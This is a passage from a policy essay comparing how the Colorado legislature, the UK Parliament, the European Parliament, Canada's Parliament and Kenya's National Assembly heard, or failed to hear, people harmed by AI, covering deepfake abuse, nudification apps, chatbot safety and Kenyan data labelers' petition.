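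Five entries can show that such a gap exists but can't measure it. Counting every entry wouldn't measure it reliably either, because the database and committee staff both rely on the news. Their lists will overlap for that reason alone, and both will miss whatever reporters miss. Entries also differ enormously in size. Robodebt, which affected more than 400,000 people, is one entry, and so is the arrest of Williams.

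A survey asking people whether AI had harmed them would not depend on news reports, but it would miss applicants who never learned about the software and include some who blame an algorithm for a manager's decision. Surveys are better suited to harms that people notice, such as a cloned voice or a deepfake. For hiring and housing, the yearly reviews in the 2024 law would have been much better evidence than surveys or news reports.

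### Advocates or recruited witnesses

Organizations can make up for some of this. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Alejandra Beatty of the Boulder Area Labor Council each testified in May 2024, August 2025 and May 2026, so they knew what was in earlier drafts. Groups like theirs hear from many people and can react to a bill in four days. They also had allies in the private working group where the 2026 bargain took shape, and where a single rejected tenant could have done little.

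Advocates who help negotiate a bill are less free to criticize it, however. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the group, warned senators that changing the bill might upset a compromise in which all sides had made concessions. He was right about how such deals work, but the people who lost the impact assessments hadn't agreed to this one, and most didn't know it was being made. Cynthia Montoya, who spoke about the chatbot bill that day, had made no deal and could tell the same committee that its compromise was worse than nothing. The advocates also disagreed with each other. The ACLU supported SB 26-189, while Consumer Reports and the legal group Towards Justice wanted amendments. When organizations speak for the people affected, a committee has no obvious way to tell which of them the bus driver would have agreed with.

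Committees could instead look for witnesses. Pedersen and colleagues found in their European study that invited participants were more varied than those who answered open calls. Colorado will soon have an unusually good way to find people, because from January 2027 companies must notify anyone a covered system helped to turn down and keep records for at least three years. The attorney general's office could ask for volunteers in those notices or, better, draw names at random. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen people said the explanation made no sense to them, the true share among everyone notified would probably be between about 21 and 39 percent. The office couldn't estimate that share from the testimony of three volunteers.

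Many of the people sampled wouldn't reply, those who did might be angrier than the rest, and companies would object to handing over applicants' names. Sampling also couldn't uncover discrimination, since 100 rejected tenants know no more about approval rates than one does. A committee needs data from the companies for that, and at the May 2026 hearing Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society asked for annual audits. Audits could find discrimination, and the sampled tenants could tell legislators whether the notices and reviews are useful. Legislators would still need advocates to argue about the wording. Of these three sources, Colorado's committees have so far heard mainly from advocates.

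How many people get a notice depends partly on rules that the Colorado Attorney General must finish before January 1, 2027. The law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, asked the office to count only cases in which the person deciding substantially relied on the system's output, and to let companies put the advance notice in an existing privacy notice. Both requests have a fair argument, since a calendar program shouldn't count as a decision-maker and people learn to ignore repeated warnings. But under the first request, the bus driver might never receive the letter that would make him a possible witness if his landlord could say that a manager had looked at the score and then made up her own mind.

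## Parliaments outside the United States, 2023–2026

Congress hears the witnesses it invites, and Colorado's legislature hears anyone who signs up. Other parliaments give harmed people a few more openings. In some, a committee is supposed to consider citizens' petitions, or the government is expected to answer a committee's report in writing. These rules made less difference than one might expect. Kenyan workers petitioned parliament about their work making ChatGPT safer, and almost three years later the petition had no visible result. The European Parliament banned apps that make fake nudes, apparently without hearing from anyone depicted in such an image.

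| | How people get heard | How they can stay out of public view | Whether the government must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK select committee | Anyone can send written evidence; the committee chooses who speaks | Private session or anonymous evidence | By convention, within two months of a report |
| European Parliament | Anyone living in the EU can petition; committees choose who speaks | Petitioners can ask for anonymity | Only if Parliament formally asks for a new law |
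| Canadian House of Commons | Anyone can send a brief; the committee chooses who speaks | Private session | Within 120 days of a report, if the committee asks, but not on a bill |
| Kenyan National Assembly | Anyone can petition | Private session, in exceptional cases | Only after the full House adopts a report |
| US Congress | The committee invites witnesses; anyone can send a statement | Pseudonym, or a closed session | No |

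In Britain, Canada and the United States, a company generally can't sue witnesses for defamation over what they tell a committee. This protects a parent who accuses a chatbot maker of causing a death from such a lawsuit, but not from harassment by strangers online or from an employer who dislikes the publicity.

### Britain's inquiry into intimate images

In March 2024 the Women and Equalities Committee, a House of Commons select committee, opened an inquiry into real and AI-made intimate images shared without consent. By May 8 it had published letters from 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Discord, according to UK Parliament's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024).

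Its first witness was Georgia Harrison, a television personality. In 2020 an ex-partner secretly filmed the two of them having sex, and the footage appeared on his account on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. A court later convicted him. Her evidence concerned AI only indirectly because the footage was real, but victims of fakes have to get them removed in much the same way.

Harrison told MPs that many platforms sent automatic replies promising an answer in four to six days. By then, she said, "your house has burnt down". She wanted platforms to pause a reported video the same day and review it afterwards, and to run a 24-hour phone line, as broadband companies do. She thought a conviction should make the footage illegal, so that platforms would know they had to remove it. She also wanted publicly funded legal help for victims, many of whom drop their cases. She said platforms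 acted only after they realized she had a public following (Women and Equalities Committee, *Non-consensual intimate image abuse*, 2024). Anna McAdams had made a similar point to Ted Cruz about Taylor Swift.

The committee heard Harrison alone, then Keily Blair, the chief executive of OnlyFans, together with David Wright, who runs the online safety charity SWGfL. Harrison therefore did not have to sit beside the head of the company that had hosted the video, whereas the artist Karla Ortiz sat beside a representative of Stability AI in the US Senate. MPs could still put Harrison's complaints to Blair the same afternoon, while the senators who heard Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had no chatbot company to question.

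A general election in July 2024 interrupted the inquiry. A new committee led by Labour MP Sarah Owen resumed it that November. The committee questioned Microsoft and Google in public, and on November 19 it heard survivors in private.

Outsiders usually cannot check evidence given in private, which was a weakness of the Dutch inquiry into childcare benefits. The British committee partly avoided this problem by using the survivors' accounts in public the next day. Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, told a senior police officer, Sam Millar, that one survivor had to repeat a three-hour account to a second officer. Someone else had to redo a four-hour interview because police had corrupted the recording. The survivors wanted a single officer to guide each victim through the process. Millar admitted that she could not promise this in every station.

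Numbers from such conversations can be distorted when they are repeated. Millar said a victim had told her about a group of 450 people targeted with deepfakes, only two of whom had a good experience with the police. A few minutes later she described 450 women who "walked into police stations" and got poor service, though some of the group may never have reported anything.

Lorna Woods, a law professor, explained at the same session why Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 had not solved the problem. The Act requires platforms to have an effective system for removing illegal content, but gives nobody the right to have a particular image taken down. If a man posts an intimate picture to humiliate his ex-wife and strangers repost it without thinking, he has committed a crime but they may not have. On the narrowest reading of the Act, their copies are therefore not illegal content. Clare McGlynn,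 also a law professor, said that going to the High Court costs at least £10,000, and recommended the cheap online process that some Canadian provinces use to order removal. The full exchange is in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024).

The committee adopted that idea in its report of March 5, 2025. It also recommended making possession of such images a crime, as it is for child sexual abuse material, according to SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025). McGlynn's public evidence is the clearest source of the first recommendation, though survivors may have asked for the same thing in private.

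### What the British government accepted

Ministers replied on May 20, about two weeks after the conventional deadline. They rejected 14 of the 19 recommendations in whole or in part, according to SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse*. SWGfL had given evidence and was disappointed with the reply, but Owen also complained that the government had refused the main proposals. On possession, ministers said it would be hard to establish whether someone holding an image lacked consent or a reasonable belief that there was consent.

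American witnesses rarely get an explanation of a committee's decisions. Nobody had to explain to Raine why the Senate Judiciary Committee limited the GUARD Act's suicide offense to minors. In Britain, Owen could answer the government's reasons one at a time. Ministers had cited Harrison's £200,000 award as proof that existing civil law worked. In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), Owen replied that Harrison had not received the money and would have had to spend much of it on lawyers.

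Owen also criticized the six-month limit on prosecuting the basic offense of sharing an image. Parliament was giving prosecutors longer for the new offense of creating a deepfake. If a man made and posted a fake in January and the woman in it found out in October, prosecutors could charge him with making it but not with posting it. Owen proposed an amendment to the government's Crime and Policing Bill to remove the limit, as any MP can do when a bill returns to the full House.

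The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on June 19, 2025, made it an offense to create an intimate deepfake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. In Dallas, Francesca Mani had asked Congress to create a similar offense, but it did not.

A survivor of deepfake abuse who uses the name Jodie had a fairly clear part in the British version. She campaigned with McGlynn, advocacy groups and *Glamour* magazine for an offense that depends on whether the victim consented, not on what the maker intended. The government adopted that test, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown* (2025). The coalition was part of the campaign and has an interest in claiming credit, but the text of the offense does match what the campaign requested. Jodie's influence came mainly from the campaign, which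 began before the committee reported.

The offense did not come into force when it passed. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about the delay, and the justice minister Baroness Levitt answered on January 19 that new criminal laws need preparation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). By then the scandal over Grok's sexualized images was weeks old, and the committee had written to the government about it. On January 21 the committee published a document on bringing the offense into force. A select committee's power to keep writing letters is modest, but most American witnesses have less support than that once a hearing ends.

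The Crime and Policing Act followed on April 29, 2026. It criminalizes making or supplying nudification tools. It also lets courts order the deletion of intimate images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Two of these provisions resemble Harrison's requests. The removal rule is a slower version of the same-day pause she asked for, and the deletion orders, which are available after a conviction, provide part of what she wanted from a guilty verdict. But she had made those requests almost two years earlier. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the removal rule on February 18, 2026, about seven weeks after the Grok scandal began, and the US Take It Down Act already set the same 48-hour limit. The scandal and the American law probably explain the timing better than her testimony does.

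Grok can't have inspired the government's plan to ban nudification tools, because SWGfL was already welcoming the plan in May 2025. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, said the ban also responded to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, who had reviewed online pornography for the government. They credited Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, who is not the committee's chair, with raising the copying of intimate images by screenshot. They did not mention the committee, but this is weak evidence against its influence because the ministers were writing to another member of the Lords about amendments there. However, the government's list of what the Act does includes neither the committee's civil process nor its possession offense.

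### The European Union's ban on nudification apps

The EU's AI Act prohibited some kinds of AI system but did not name nudification apps. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes meant to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading on the bill also left a ban on nudification apps out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

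After the worldwide outrage over Grok, several political groups considered amendments, and the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees backed a ban on "nudification" apps in March 2026. RTÉ's *MEPs back proposed ban on 'nudification' apps* connected the vote to the outrage. The Greens/EFA group says the ban came from its amendment, but other groups were working on the same idea, so it probably had more than one author. According to Euronews (2026), Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who led on the bill for the civil liberties committee, saw the package as a chance to fill a gap in the law. He said citizens expected the ban.

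The full Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against creating such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

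The second part matters most for a general chatbot such as Grok, because its maker can say it was built for something else. The US Take It Down Act bans neither kind of system.

Survivors do not seem to have testified in the European Parliament on the ban. Anyone living in the EU can petition Parliament, and its petitions committee sometimes invites petitioners to speak. But a petition would probably have been too slow, because Parliament took its position only about four months after the Commission's proposal. The victims influenced the law through news coverage of what had happened to them. Millions of people had seen the story, so MEPs did not need a witness to tell them the images were harmful, and they responded with an amendment.

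Survivors might still have improved the result. Harrison and the British survivors talked mostly about getting images taken down and being taken seriously by the police. A ban on tools does neither for a woman whose picture is already circulating. Legislators can also think of banning a product without help, but few would guess that a victim may have to give the same three-hour statement twice.

The package that included the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as industry wanted. These systems include software used in hiring and lending. As in Colorado, people rejected by such software are hard to find and rarely in the news. The package therefore protected victims the public could picture but delayed protection for these less visible people.

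Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Twenty-three MEPs had abstained in the vote on Parliament's negotiating position. The final vote covered the whole package, so the increase doesn't show that MEPs' support for the ban had weakened.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The House of Commons industry committee received the bill in April 2023. Canadian committees hear witnesses on a bill and then amend it themselves, so anyone harmed by AI who testified would have been speaking to the people who could change the text.

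The witnesses were mainly professors, lawyers, executives and heads of organizations. At one meeting that fall, members heard from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, OpenMedia and two other groups. The monitoring group said the government had written the AI part without public consultation (IAPP, 2023). No one with a first-hand account of being harmed by AI seems to have spoken at any of the meetings.

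On December 7, 2023, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the bill was open to regulatory capture because the industry department would both promote AI and regulate it. The witness compared this to nuclear regulators, which the witness said inevitably favor commercial interests. An injured person would be unlikely to notice this kind of flaw, and neither big companies nor the department had much reason to point it out.

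Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, supported the bill that day but wanted major amendments. He said it ignored the collecting and labeling of data, which he described as 80 percent of the work. Shee was speaking for data workers who were not there. Some who had labeled text for OpenAI had by then petitioned Kenya's parliament, but nothing suggests that the Canadian committee heard from any of them.

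Organizations with very different interests complained about the process. The minister had announced extensive changes to the bill's AI section in November 2023, after the hearings had begun, so early witnesses had commented on wording that he already meant to replace. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce said the committee had heard Big Tech on the bill but had not let Canadian businesses testify on its newer AI section, according to CKPG Today's *MPs to move on AI bill without testimony from Canadian companies* (2024). The Assembly of First Nations and civil society groups criticized the process more strongly in The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*. Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, blamed too much reliance on talks with industry.

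The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The disputes probably slowed the committee and left the bill unfinished by then, but its critics did not directly cause its death. Because the committee was studying a bill, the government did not have to answer the objections in writing.

In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the victims became widely known in Canada. In June the Canadian government proposed a digital safety bill that would require chatbots to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The shooting may help explain why the bill covers violence as well as suicide. Safety advocates quoted in Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* said the bill needed more work.

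On September 29, after press reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. It was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*. Survivors and other plaintiffs have brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs' statements about ChatGPT's role are allegations.

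No parliamentary committee appears to have heard the Canadian families by early December. They may still be invited, since Garcia and Raine also went to court before they testified in the US Senate. So far, as with the Grok victims in Europe, the families' experiences have influenced politicians who have not questioned them.

### The Kenyan petition

In July 2023 four Kenyans who had worked on ChatGPT asked their parliament for an investigation. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing company that OpenAI had hired to label disturbing text so that its software could learn to recognize it. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* named them as Richard Mwaura, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Mwaura and Bill Mulinya, and listed descriptions of rape, murder, suicide and sexual violence against children among the material. Some said they now had post-traumatic stress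 disorder. Unlike Garcia's son and Robert Williams, who were harmed by finished AI products, these workers were harmed by the work of building one.

The petitioners asked the Public Petitions Committee to examine conditions at Sama and similar companies, and the labor ministry's role in protecting workers. They also asked for the government to withdraw the licenses of companies that exploit young Kenyans, and for a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. OpenAI acknowledged that the work had been "challenging", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. Sama told The Standard that it had left content moderation in March 2023, had never completed its pilot project with OpenAI and no longer worked with the company (*Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*).

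Kenya's constitution gives everyone the right to petition parliament, a stronger right than any an American victim has in Congress. Committees are normally supposed to report within about three months. But the workers' petition is missing from the National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), an official list that runs to March 2026. The House may still have received it, because the list skips more than two dozen 2023 petition numbers. There is no sign of a committee report or a government reply.

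Other petitions on the list show what the workers might have expected.

| Petition | Reached the House | Committee reported | House adopted the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban TikTok | August 2023 | September 2024 | February 2026 |
| Law on robotics and AI professionals | November 2023 | Still pending | None |
| Protect motorcycle riders who work through apps | September 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |

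Kenya's National Assembly held a full inquiry into the TikTok petition, which a consultancy's chief executive had brought. It heard him along with bloggers, content creators and regulators, and he dropped his demand for a ban in favor of rules. The process took two and a half years. More than 40 of the roughly 100 petitions on the list were still pending, so delay is common and not specific to AI.

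The riders did much better. An established association presented their petition, and it went to the transport committee instead of the overloaded petitions committee. Their case suggests that gig workers can use the procedure if they have an organization and a committee that knows their industry. The ChatGPT workers, who had been on temporary contracts, were less able to keep pressing for an answer.

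In September 2024, a court allowed workers to sue locally over conditions in Kenya's outsourcing industry. The next bill on outsourcing would make companies answerable to their employees, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, but it worried tech workers more than it reassured them. Thirty-five of them sued to stop it, alleging that the Senate had held no public sessions and had favored technology companies, and that the president had promised to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*.

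Both descriptions could be partly true. A law that makes the local employer responsible for workers' claims may also make it harder for the workers to sue a richer foreign client such as Meta. The petitioners of 2023 had wanted both outsourcing companies and their clients to face more scrutiny, so a law that shielded the clients would have left them worse off than having no law.

The lawsuit depended on a right that American witnesses lack. Kenya's constitution requires parliament to involve the public in making laws, and courts can strike down laws passed without that involvement. Cynthia Montoya could ask Colorado's governor to veto the chatbot bill she opposed, but she could not challenge it in court on the ground that legislators had failed to consult parents while drafting it. The Kenyan right helps only people who can afford a lawyer or find one to help, as these workers did through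 a group called The Oversight Lab. The Kenyan bill was still before parliament in December 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions.
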